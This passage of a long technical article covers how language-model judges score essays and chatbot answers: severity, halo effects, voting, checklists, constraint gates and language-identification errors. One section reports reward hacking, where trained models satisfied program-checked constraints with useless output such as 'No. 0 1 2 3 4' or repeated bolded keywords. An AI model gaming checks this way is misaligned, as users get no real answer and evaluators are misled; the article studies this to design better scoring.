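| Severe judge (−189) | 311 | 411 | 511 | 1.0 | 0 |

Severity therefore matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Portuguese essays passed on the human score but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli then estimated the judge's average offset from 100 human-marked essays and corrected for it. This cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. Similarly, if a severe judge fails the English mortgage answer only because it marks everything low, correcting its severity could make it pass the answer and miss the broken constraint.

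The human scores came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their raters. This makes it uncertain how far each judge is from a proper human standard, but it doesn't affect the differences between judges. The English essays allow a better comparison because two trained raters marked each one. Those raters' averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the most lenient and most severe judges were 15% to 33% apart. Eleven judges will naturally have a wider range than two raters, but on a matched measure of spread, the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

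A judge's severity also depends on the rubric's wording. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the judges stayed in nearly the same order of severity in Portuguese (Kendall's tau of 0.89) but not in English (0.56).

Subtracting a constant from a judge's scores may not correct them, because the gap between judge and human scores can vary with the quality of the essay. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 below it for the strongest. This compression of scores into a narrower range resembles central tendency in human raters, but some of it is regression to the mean, since the essays with the lowest human scores include many that the humans marked too low. A check that avoided this problem found the same compression in two of the four English sets, none in the third, and the opposite pattern in the fourth.

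Language-model judges don't always differ greatly in severity. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), AI raters differed less in average severity than human raters did, but their scores were less reliable. With two tasks and two raters, the generalizability coefficient, which estimates how consistent scores would be with other tasks and raters, was 0.71 for AI raters and 0.81 for humans.

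### Why repeated scoring doesn't make a judge accurate

A judge's score for an essay can be wrong because the judge is severe, because it reacts oddly to that particular essay, or because its output varies at random between runs. Averaging several runs reduces only the random variation. Sunkavalli measured consistency with a dependability coefficient:

φ(k) = V(essay) / (V(essay) + V(run) / k)

V(essay) is the variance between essays, V(run) is the variance between repeated scores for the same essay, and k is the number of runs. With the study's average variances for Portuguese (13,716 between essays and 1,877 between runs), φ is about 0.88 for one run and 0.96 for three. The formula does not include severity, so a judge could score every essay 189 points too low and still have a coefficient close to 1.

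Nine of the twelve judges reached 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two runs. Accuracy was worse. In three of the four English sets, even the best judge differed more from the human marks than the two trained raters differed from each other.

Other studies support the distinction between a judge's consistency and its agreement with human raters. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, had GPT-5.4, two smaller versions of it and Gemini 3 Flash check students' mathematical explanations against short checklists. Using the majority vote from seven runs instead of a single run raised kappa with human raters by no more than 0.02. The models already agreed with themselves across runs, with kappas of 0.89 to 0.97, so there was little random error for voting to remove. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean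 Reliability*, found a more extreme case in two small, older judges. They gave more than 92% of responses the same score three times, but their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can make a judge worse at catching violations of a hard constraint, because voting makes the judge's most common verdict even more common. Suppose a judge catches a wrong-language answer in 10% of independent runs. A majority vote over three runs catches it only 2.8% of the time, because at least two runs must catch it. If the judge catches it in 90% of runs, the same vote raises the rate to 97.2%.

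Adding different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges and a classifier on seven sets of texts with graded criteria. On every set, the four agreed with each other more than with the human labels. For essays by English learners, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels. Noisy labels or shared severity could also produce this pattern, but agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right.

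### How to compute halo from residuals

To separate halo from real similarity between traits, Sunkavalli used the Rasch model to predict each mark, then looked for patterns in the errors:

1. Fit the model to all the marks.
2. Subtract the predicted mark from the actual one to get a residual, and standardise it.
3. For each judge, correlate the residuals for every pair of traits across the essays. The five ENEM traits make ten pairs.
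4. Average those correlations.

Suppose the model predicts 120 for both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 for both. Both residuals are +40 before standardising. If the judge then gives another essay 40 points less than predicted on both traits, and the two residuals keep rising and falling together across essays, their correlation will be high. A judge without halo would sometimes mark grammar above the prediction and argument below it. Real links between traits can also raise the correlation if the model doesn't account for them.

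On the Portuguese essays, the twelve judges' halo averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human raters on two of the English sets had a halo between 0 and 0.07 on one set and 0.26 on the other, or about 0.15 when pooled. The judges' average exceeded the pooled human figure by just over 0.10, the margin Sunkavalli had fixed in advance, so the judges seemed to be at or above the human range.

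But this comparison mixed two languages and two rubrics, so Sunkavalli had eleven judges mark the same English essays for the same traits as the human raters. Sunkavalli then fitted one statistical model per set to the judges' and raters' marks together, and the result was the reverse of the earlier one.

| English essays | Judges' halo: range (median) | Two trained raters' halo |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 (0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
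| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 (0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had more halo than the more affected human rater on either set. But the human figures also rose sharply even though the human marks had not changed, probably because the eleven judges supplied most of the marks and so largely determined each essay's estimated quality. If a human rater liked an essay more than the judges did, all that rater's marks would exceed the predictions, which the calculation treats as halo. The second comparison may therefore be unfair to the humans.

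Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the check was planned only after the first result was known. There is no credible evidence that language-model judges have more halo than trained raters, but the study doesn't establish that they have less.

### Separate calls reduce some kinds of halo

In another exploratory test, six of the cheaper judges marked 125 Portuguese essays with a separate call for each trait. Halo fell for five of the six, and the median dropped from 0.31 to 0.16. When a judge produces all the marks in one call, an early mark can influence the later ones. Separate calls prevent this, as does assigning each trait to a different rater in an exam marked by people.

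A judge's verdict on one rubric item can also change with the other items in the prompt, even when the response stays the same. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes such cases.

Separate calls don't stop a judge from noticing an essay's other qualities, because it still reads the whole text. Li and Chaturvedi (2026) measured how those other qualities influence scores for summaries, stories and conversations in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*. For a quality such as relevance, they divided texts with the same human score into two halves, one where the texts' other qualities were about as good as their relevance and one where they were clearly better or worse. A judge that considers only relevance should match the human scores equally well in both halves.

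Every model tested did significantly worse on the second half for at least some qualities, even when it judged each quality separately. Judging all the qualities together widened the average gap in correlation for Qwen3-32B from 0.164 to 0.205, but barely changed it for Llama 3.3 70B and slightly narrowed it for Gemma 3 27B. Telling the models to ignore the other qualities changed the gap by 0.003 or less.

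A more successful method, DimCheck, edits the judge's written reasoning. A model removes any evidence about qualities other than the one being scored, and the judge then scores the text again using the edited reasoning. The average gap fell by between 0.019 and 0.025 for all three models, but most of it remained.

Judges don't simply apply one general impression to every criterion, though. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of two judges as they scored summaries on one criterion at a time. Each criterion had its own set of features that distinguished good summaries from bad ones. Simple classifiers trained on these features usually matched expert ratings better than the judges' own scores did. A judge's activations can contain useful information that its score doesn't reflect, although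 this doesn't show that the judge had reached the right verdict internally.

### Overall scores and separate trait scores

If judges rely on a general impression, their overall scores might predict the reference marks for individual traits as well as their separate trait scores do. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, tested this on 140 English essays, nearly all by learners in Asia. The reference scores came from 12 consistent raters chosen from 80. The table shows how well each judge's ranking of the essays matched the reference ranking for three of the ten traits.

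| Rater | Complexity: asked for trait / overall | Logicality: asked for trait / overall | Willingness to communicate: asked for trait / overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.848 / 0.927 | 0.810 / 0.921 | 0.340 / 0.910 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.753 / 0.738 | 0.769 / 0.764 | 0.457 / 0.754 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.814 / 0.758 | 0.824 / 0.771 | 0.554 / 0.724 |
| One human rater per essay | 0.737 / 0.763 | 0.723 / 0.762 | 0.696 / 0.750 |

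GPT-4.1 and the human raters predicted all three traits better when asked for an overall score than when asked about each trait itself. The other two judges predicted complexity and logicality slightly better when asked about those traits.

This doesn't prove that the judges had a halo effect. The reference overall scores correlated at 0.976 to 0.993 with the reference scores for these traits, so any good overall score would predict the trait scores well. The human raters also gave their overall mark first, which may have introduced a halo effect into the reference scores.

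Bannò and colleagues therefore also tested whether judges could identify which traits were unusually weak or strong for a particular writer. They measured this with F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. Random guessing would score about 12. For weaknesses, GPT-4.1 averaged 33.7 and a single human rater 31.4. For strengths, GPT-4.1 scored 32.0 and the human 34.6. GPT-4.1 could tell the traits apart to some extent, but neither it nor the human did so reliably.

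In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) found that open-weight judges agreed with humans more on overall scores than on separate traits. The best judge, Llama 3.1 70B, had a weighted kappa of 0.60 for overall scores on one set of essays. For traits, its best results were 0.41 on a second set and 0.32 on a third. Because the essays and rubrics also differed, the study can't show how much of the gap came from asking for separate marks.

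The effect of prompt length is clearer because Kucia and colleagues tested prompts of different lengths on the same essays. Full rubric descriptions raised Llama 3.1 70B's kappa for overall scores from 0.53 to 0.60 but lowered its kappa on the six-trait set from 0.32 to 0.24. The researchers suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with each other.

Severity also varied between traits. With short prompts, the same judge scored cohesion only 0.12 points lower than humans did on a five-point scale, but scored grammar and spelling conventions more than one point lower. This is further evidence that judges do not score on meaning alone.

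### Whether halo explains missed constraints

None of these studies tested whether halo makes a judge pass an answer in the wrong language. They measured essay traits that vary by degree and are usually correlated. Language compliance can be completely independent of quality, as in the mortgage answer.

The residual method also can't show which trait influenced the other. Poor grammar lowering the marks for argument could produce the same correlation as a strong argument raising the marks for grammar, but only the second would resemble good content hiding a violation. A judge could also miss every violation without any halo effect. If it gave every answer full marks for language without checking, those marks would never vary, so they couldn't correlate with the marks for other traits.

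A direct test would give the judge good and poor answers that are all in the wrong language. If the halo effect causes misses, the judge should wrongly accept the language of the good answers more often than that of the poor ones, and this difference should shrink when the judge assesses language in a separate call.

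## Checking constraints before quality and letting a failure decide the score

When a student writes a good essay in the wrong language, scorers of US state writing tests give it a condition code instead of marking it on the rubric. Smarter Balanced, whose tests several states use, has five codes. The last column of the table comes from ETS's *Hand Scoring Condition Codes*, a guide for scorers in California.

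| Code | Response | Effect on an essay's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Nothing written | Zero on every trait |
| Insufficient | Random keystrokes, "I don't know", or too short to judge | Zero on every trait |
| Non-scorable language | Not in English (in mathematics, not in English or Spanish) | Zero on every trait |
| Off topic | Unrelated to the task or its sources | Zero on every trait |
| Off purpose | On the topic, but clearly not written for the assigned purpose | Zero on two traits; grammar, spelling and punctuation still scored |

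A long, well-written essay can therefore get a zero. The family and the school can see why from the code, and the Ohio Department of Education's *Ohio's State Tests* explains that such a zero is not "earned."

The California Department of Education's *Condition Codes for the ELA Writing Extended Response* justifies the language rule by what the test measures. A Spanish essay can't show how well a student writes in English. The same reasoning probably explains why the mathematics test accepts Spanish.

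Ohio's rules include a partial gate, in which a failure cancels only some of the marks. An off-topic essay loses its marks for organisation and evidence, but scorers still mark its grammar, spelling and punctuation. Essays in another language or with fewer than 11 words get no marks. When Ohio's scoring software detects that a response may need a code but can't determine which one, a human scorer decides.

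### The same procedure for an automated judge

An evaluator can apply this practice to model responses in six steps:

1. List the constraints in force, including those from the system prompt, earlier messages and the user's choice of language.
2. Sort them into those a program can check and those that need judgment.
3. Run the programs.
4. Ask a judge about the remaining constraints, one by one.
5. Score quality on a rubric that leaves the constraints out.
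6. Combine the results under a rule chosen in advance, and report any failed constraint next to the score.

Checking constraints first keeps the quality score out of the judge's context when the judge decides whether a response meets a constraint. It also saves money, because a response that has already scored zero may not need a quality score. The order doesn't change how the final score is calculated.

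In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested whether the sorting in step 2 is worthwhile. Each method had to pick the better of two responses. In some pairs, the worse response broke only constraints on length, format or keywords, and in others only constraints on style or content.

| Method | Length, format, keywords | Style, content |
|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 60.6% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B only | 19.7% | 45.3% |
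| QwQ-32B only | 31.5% | 48.1% |
| Programs and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the figures below that probably mean that a method often gave both responses the same verdict, which counted as a failure. Both judges are now old, and the judges in IF-RewardBench did best on numerical and format constraints, so the programs' lead may have shrunk. Programs are still cheaper and give the same verdict every time.

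Some constraints need both a program and a language model to check them. Suppose the mortgage answer must state the correct monthly payment. A program can compare two amounts, but it may not be able to identify which of several amounts in the answer is the monthly payment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the target. The language model isn't given the target, so it can't copy the target instead of extracting the value.

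### Averages, gates, caps and deductions

Suppose a rubric has four quality criteria and one for language, each marked from 1 to 5, and an answer needs an average of 4 to pass. The English mortgage answer gets 5 on each quality criterion and 1 for language. Its average is (5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 1) / 5 = 4.2, so it passes despite the lowest possible mark for language.

Adding more quality criteria makes the violation count for even less. If nine criteria score 5 and language scores 1, the average is 4.6. The English answer would fall below 4 only if language carried more than a quarter of the total weight.

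The next table compares this average with three other rules, which start from the average of the four quality marks. If the language is wrong, a gate sets the score to 0, a cap limits it to a chosen maximum (here 2), and a deduction subtracts a fixed amount (here 2 points, with a floor of 0).

| Scoring rule | Excellent answer in English (quality 5) | Poor answer in English (quality 1) | Middling answer in Spanish (quality 3) |
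|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five marks | 4.2 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cap at 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Deduction of 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The average ranks the excellent English answer first, although a user who reads only Spanish would get more from the mediocre Spanish one. The gate and the cap both rank the Spanish answer first. The gate also gives the two English answers the same score, while the cap keeps some of the difference between them.

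A large enough deduction works as a gate. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, the score is:

r = G × Σ(w × v) / Σw

Here *v* is 1 for each criterion the agent meets and 0 for each one it fails, *w* is the criterion's weight, and *G* is 1 only if the agent meets every mandatory requirement. One version of the scoring code instead subtracts 1 for each failed mandatory requirement and raises any negative result to 0. The two methods always give the same score, because the weighted fraction can't exceed 1. *CARE* (2026) uses the same kind of multiplication and calls it a veto.

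Yu and colleagues use a slightly less strict gate. They score each criterion from 0 to 1 and label some as essential. The total becomes 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly met. A response can partly meet one essential criterion without triggering this rule, but mixing languages always sets the total to 0.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how a weighted sum lets minor points offset a serious omission. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Naming a concrete medical item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points.

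They then grouped the same criteria so that an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. Padding an answer by naming an item no longer raised the score, but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8 points. A critical requirement may therefore need a separate check that decides the score if the answer fails it.

### A gate that doesn't depend on the judge

All the rules in the table depend on the judge giving the English answer a low mark for language. If the judge missed the violation and gave a 5, the answer would pass under every rule. A gate based on the judge's own verdict can only give more weight to violations that the judge detects.

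Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the language check to a separate program and multiplying the two results:

score = quality score × language check

The check is 1 if the response is in the same language as the question and 0 if it isn't. The English answer about wedding planning, which GPT-3.5 had given a 3, then scores 3 × 0 = 0. Over the 50 test questions, a model's total can range from 0 to 150.

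The formula is too strict for some requests. If a user asks in Spanish for an English translation, a correct response is in English and scores 0. Chen and colleagues mention translation and code as possible exceptions, and they told their human raters that an instruction could override the usual requirement. An automatic check needs the same exception, so it should compare the response's language with the language the request calls for.

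### How language identification goes wrong

Many language identification programs, including OpenLID, which Chen and colleagues used, are built on fastText. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) explains that fastText adds up numerical representations of a text's words and short letter sequences, then uses the total to score each language. This method doesn't require understanding the text and is usually enough to identify several paragraphs of ordinary Spanish or English, but it has some common sources of error.

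*CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collects short sentences that are correct in two closely related languages, such as "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is both Czech and Slovak. OpenLID labelled 91% of the Czech–Slovak sentences as Czech. It labelled 72% of the Spanish–Catalan sentences as Spanish, 1% as Catalan and 27% as a third language. If users had asked for Catalan, a gate based on these labels would have given 99% of those correct sentences a zero. The sentences averaged about six words and were deliberately difficult, so a full mortgage explanation would be much less likely to be mislabelled, but the errors would still mainly affect users of the less common language in each pair.

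Unusual spelling can cause worse errors. When Tichý and Libovický rewrote Russian in Latin letters, OpenLID and two of the three other programs had an F1 of 0. Removing accents from Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese did much less damage. Fedorova and colleagues found that an earlier version of OpenLID labelled Serbian in Latin script as Bosnian or Croatian because its Serbian training data was all in Cyrillic. After they added Latin-script training data, the new version still recognised only 54% of Latin-script Serbian sentences from parliamentary debates.

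Short texts give a program less to work with, as *ILID* (2025) notes, so a single foreign name can change the label. Fedorova and colleagues describe Serbian news about Croatia as one source of confusion. A long quotation could have the same effect. A program that has only language labels must also label code as one of those languages. Fedorova and colleagues therefore added a "not a language" label, and an evaluator can also remove code before the check.

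Some correct answers have no identifiable language. If a user asks in Spanish for a monthly payment, "€1,250" is a complete reply. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* labels numbers, formulae and short names shared between languages as "indeterminate". A gate needs a similar outcome besides pass and fail, so that it doesn't count these answers as violations.

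A program that returns one label for the whole response may miss a violation in mixed text. For example, it may label an answer "Spanish" even though the final paragraph is in English. Checking each line would reveal the English paragraph, but would also give the program more short texts to mislabel. *MixLID* (2026) labels each word using its context, which suits answers that switch language within a sentence.

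In translation tasks, a response can correctly use two languages. If a Spanish speaker asks for an English letter to a bank, a good response might contain the letter in English and a short note in Spanish. The evaluator has to record which language each part requires. *LIFT* (2026) does this for constraints in general by attaching each one to a section of the response and checking it only there.

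Using two programs can reduce false alarms. Fedorova and colleagues accepted a label only if OpenLID-v3 and another program, GlotLID, agreed. This gave the lowest rate of false labels on three general benchmarks, but the two programs never agreed when labeling a set of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users. A cautious gate would give a zero only if both programs identified the same wrong language, and would send disagreements to a person, as Ohio does with uncertain codes.

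### What other program checks can and can't cover

IFEval's checks are templates with blanks, such as "Answer with at most {N} words". The evaluator fills in the number, and a short function counts the words and returns true or false. For the looser check, Zhou and colleagues apply every combination of their three edits to the response (to the formatting, the first line and the last line), which gives eight versions including the original. The response passes if any version does.

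A program also needs a way to identify which text to check. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), models had to put their answers between tags so that the programs could check only the answers. Gemini Pro used the tags in only 47% of its responses. When the tags were missing, the programs checked the whole response, so an introductory sentence could push a compliant answer over its word limit.

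Rules written for English may need changes for other languages. *MaXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 23 languages, had to allow for Bengali numerals and the wider punctuation marks of Chinese and Japanese. It uses programs to check 32 of its 47 types of instruction and a language model to check the rest, including those on style and tone.

A ready-made set of checks may leave out the constraint that matters most. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) lists 8,887 constraints that a program can check, drawn from about 5,000 prompts. More than 70% concern a required word or phrase, the number of paragraphs, or how the response begins. The constraints fall into 11 types, none of which covers the response's language or register.

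Register is difficult for a program to check even when grammar marks it. If a bank requires formal address in Spanish, a program can search for *usted* and *tú*, but Spanish speakers often leave the pronoun out. Without it, *tiene* can mean the formal "you have", "he has" or "she has". An answer can also use *usted* throughout and still be full of slang. Finding *tú* is therefore useful evidence of a violation, but its absence doesn't prove compliance.

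In *Bank-World*, a response that fails a program check tied to a criterion also fails that criterion, and the judge can still fail a response that passes the check. This works only if the program rarely reports a failure wrongly. For example, a search for *tú* would need to skip quotations.

### When a gate does more harm than good

A response can satisfy a constraint and still be useless. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that DeepSeek V4 Pro answered with a full explanation, rated 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The program that checked the constraint gave this response full credit, but its quality rating was 2.00.

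*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes an even stranger case, in which a model trained on constraint checks was asked about a flower shop's profits and told to use certain keywords and highlight parts of its answer. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never solved the problem.

These examples are a strong argument against scoring constraints alone, but a weaker one against gates. If a gate multiplies the quality score, the list of five numbers keeps its quality score of 2 instead of getting full marks. But an excellent explanation containing six numbers gets 0 and ranks below the list. Few users would agree with that ranking, because they hardly care how many numbers a response contains. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their program-checked constraints may seem unnatural or contrived.

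They also tried a rule that adjusts the score for quality after the constraint check. A response that earns credit for its constraints gains 1 point if a reward model scores it above 7 and loses 0.5 if it doesn't. If a single constraint is worth 1 point, a good compliant response gets 2, a poor compliant one gets 0.5, and any response that breaks the constraint gets 0. This separates good compliant answers from bad ones, but an excellent answer with a trivial violation still scores below a poor one that complies.

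A gate can also be too harsh when the requirement is unclear. Someone who writes in Spanish may read English equally well and care only about getting the right interest rate. If the language requirement is only implied, the evaluator can't be sure that an English answer is useless to that person.

False alarms do more harm under a gate than under other rules. Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses are in the wrong language, and a program catches all 10 but also flags 2% of the 990 compliant ones. About 20 compliant answers then get a zero, twice as many as the answers that deserve it. If violations capped the score at 2 instead, a false alarm would lower a 5 to a 2 rather than to a zero.

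Each additional gate raises the risk of wrongly failing a compliant response. If ten checks each have a specificity of 98% and their errors are independent, a fully compliant response has only an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of passing them all.

Even with perfect checks, a rule that requires a response to meet every constraint can fail many answers. On the difficult three-constraint instructions in *ReFormBench*, DeepSeek V4 Pro met all three constraints about 66% of the time. This rule would therefore give about a third of the model's responses a zero, however good they were otherwise. That is reasonable if any violation makes the response unusable, but excessive if some violations are as minor as an extra heading.

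### Which constraints deserve a gate

The choice between a gate, a cap and a deduction depends on how much damage the violation does and how reliable the check is. A gate suits an explicit requirement whose violation makes the response unusable, if false alarms are rare. A cap suits a serious violation that leaves some value in the response, or one that the evaluator can't confirm with enough confidence. A deduction is enough for a minor violation.

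| Treatment | Language | Format and length | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Whole answer in English when the user explicitly required Spanish | Invalid JSON that another program has to read | Rarely suitable, because checks are less reliable |
| Cap | Whole answer in English when the user's language only implied Spanish; several English paragraphs in a Spanish answer | Twice the requested length | Informal address throughout a formal letter |
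| Deduction | A stray English word | A few words over a limit meant as a guide; one missing heading | A single casual phrase |

A partial gate is useful when the evaluator wants to measure several things separately. As with Ohio's off-topic essays, the English mortgage answer could score zero on meeting the user's request but keep its score for factual accuracy. A researcher comparing how well models understand mortgages could use the accuracy score, while a bank choosing a chatbot for Spanish-speaking customers would use the score for meeting the request.

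The same violation may need different treatment in different settings. If a user sets a 200-word limit just to keep an explanation short, a 210-word answer deserves a small deduction at most. If the answer has to fit a web form that rejects anything over the limit, it should fail regardless of its quality.

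## How to ask the judge about each constraint

No program can check whether a letter keeps a formal tone or an answer stays in character as a bank's spokesperson. For constraints like these, the evaluator has to ask a language model, and how the evaluator asks affects how many violations the model finds.

### One overall verdict or a list of constraints

Wen and colleagues tested nine language models both with a checklist and with overall comparisons. Averaged over all types of instruction, all nine matched the human ranking better with the checklist. The table shows Kendall's tau for seven of them.

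| Judge | Overall | Checklist | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.513 | 0.572 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.456 | 0.519 | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.288 | 0.395 | 0.107 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.270 | 0.422 | 0.152 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.178 | 0.356 | 0.178 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.054 | 0.238 | 0.184 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.048 | 0.181 | 0.133 |

If no responses tied, GLM-4.6 would have ordered 63.5% of pairs correctly without the checklist and 71.1% with it. The two strongest judges improved least, perhaps because they could already find most of the constraints themselves. Human annotators using the checklist reached 0.755.

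The checklists were unusually good. A language model drafted them, and people then corrected every one. An evaluator who lets a model write the list unsupervised may gain less, because a judge can't give a verdict on a constraint the list leaves out.

Reward models can't use a checklist, because they output only one score. The best of those trained to score responses directly reached a tau of 0.133, equivalent to ordering about 57% of pairs correctly. When the instructions included a system prompt, none of these models exceeded 0.054, so their rankings were close to random. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B did worse than the best reward model when they judged responses as a whole, but they improved when they had a checklist.

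### Where the checklist comes from

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) built checklists for general qualities such as fluency. People split each quality into parts and wrote a yes-or-no question for each part. A language model then added variations and more detailed questions, and removed any that were redundant or irrelevant. The score was the share of questions the judge answered "yes".

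The main benefit was greater agreement between judges. Across 12 models grading summaries, Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.19 when the judges gave scores on a scale and 0.48 when they answered the questions. Correlation with human ratings rose a lot for some judges (from 0.32 to 0.50 for GPT-4o) and barely for others (from 0.51 to 0.52 for GPT-4 Turbo). Yes-or-no scales also made human raters more consistent, but for both models and humans, consistency is weaker evidence than accuracy.

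The questions in CheckEval come from a definition of quality, so they wouldn't include a particular user's request for formal address. Another method, TICK, suits explicit constraints better because, according to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025), it generates the checklist from the instruction itself. Evaluators no longer have to build such methods from scratch, because *AutoChecklist* (2026) provides ten ready-made configurations in one software library.

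Checklists don't improve every kind of judging. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested six ways of writing them with eight judges. In pairwise judging, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. The researchers also tried using a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed. This significantly improved pairwise accuracy in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method, but it did not significantly improve the scoring of single responses.

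Giving the judge a checklist only when its verdicts vary between runs would be risky for hard constraints. A judge that overlooks informal address in all ten runs is consistent, so it would never receive the checklist that might correct it.

Naming the items to check is only part of the benefit. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed facts from clinical notes and asked judges to compare the notes with transcripts of the consultations. The judges seldom noticed the omissions. They scored a note with an omission below its intact version in 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the fault was an added or altered statement, they scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs. Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not make the judges usable for finding omissions.

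The judge detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. The list alone accounted for about a third of the improvement, and a separate verdict on each fact accounted for the rest. Even so, one version of this method flagged only 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of intact notes. Another version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact ones.

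A user's request is easier to turn into a list than a medical consultation is, because the user has already said what the answer must contain. If the mortgage explanation has to mention early repayment charges, the evaluator should ask about those charges by name, because a general question such as "Is anything missing?" leaves the judge to work out what to look for.

### Reasoning and repeated votes

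Many current models can reason in writing before they answer. Wen and colleagues turned this reasoning off for two judges. In a separate test, they left it on and took a majority vote over several runs. The figures are again Kendall's tau.

| Setting | GLM-4.6, checklist | GLM-4.6, overall | Qwen-3-32B, checklist | Qwen-3-32B, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run with reasoning | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
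| One run without reasoning | 0.284 | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.106 |
| Majority of 3 | 0.460 | 0.297 | 0.298 | 0.147 |
| Majority of 5 | 0.484 | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.165 |
| Majority of 7 | 0.484 | 0.304 | 0.298 | 0.163 |
| Majority of 9 | 0.480 | 0.293 | 0.294 | 0.158 |

Without reasoning, GLM-4.6 lost 32.7% of its checklist correlation and most of the checklist's advantage. Qwen-3-32B lost less and still ranked responses much better with the checklist than without it. Two models are too few to show how much reasoning helps in general, but evaluators who turn it off to save money should check how the verdicts change.

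Voting across runs helped GLM-4.6 up to five runs, and nine were no better than five. With a checklist, voting helped Qwen-3-32B only slightly, and going beyond three runs added nothing.

Taking a majority vote over several runs can also reinforce a judge's misses. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents grading software that also offers an "any vote" rule. An evaluator could use this rule to flag a response if the judge finds a violation in at least one run.

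| Rule over three runs | Violations caught | Compliant responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| Single run, for comparison | 60% | 95% |
| Majority finds a breach | 64.8% | 99.3% |
| Any run finds a breach | 93.6% | 85.7% |

Real judges repeat most of their mistakes from one run to the next, so both rules would change the rates less than this. The "any vote" rule raises too many false alarms to justify an automatic zero, but it suits a first screening where a person checks whatever it flags.

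### One constraint per call or the whole list at once

Using a separate call for each criterion roughly halved the halo effect in Sunkavalli's essay judges. That is a good reason to expect more accurate verdicts, but the direct evidence on accuracy is less encouraging. Rao and Callison-Burch, who compared language-model judges with classifiers, ran three inexpensive judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on nine sets of texts, once with a call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call.

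That made 27 comparisons. In 16, the two methods' accuracy was within five percentage points, and another seven were inconclusive. Only four showed a clear difference. Reading the whole rubric at once raised Luna's and Gemini's accuracy by about six points on essays by English learners, but lowered Luna's by 5.3 points on long answers to questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on an assistant's replies.

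Two of the nine sets used only yes-or-no criteria, which are closest to hard constraints, and all six comparisons on those sets were in the "equally accurate" group. CheckEval also found no noticeable difference in a pilot test, so it put several questions in each prompt to save money.

Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.23 to 1.82 times as much, depending on the judge. Most of the cost came from the text that the judges generated, including their reasoning, and a judge has to generate much of that text for every criterion whether the calls are separate or combined. Two of the providers also charged less for the instructions repeated in every request.

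These results measure overall accuracy, so they could hide a change in the number of missed violations if violations were rare. Since an extra call costs little, a reasonable compromise is to give a constraint its own call if violating it decides the score, and to group the minor constraints together.

### Why panels and cascades add little

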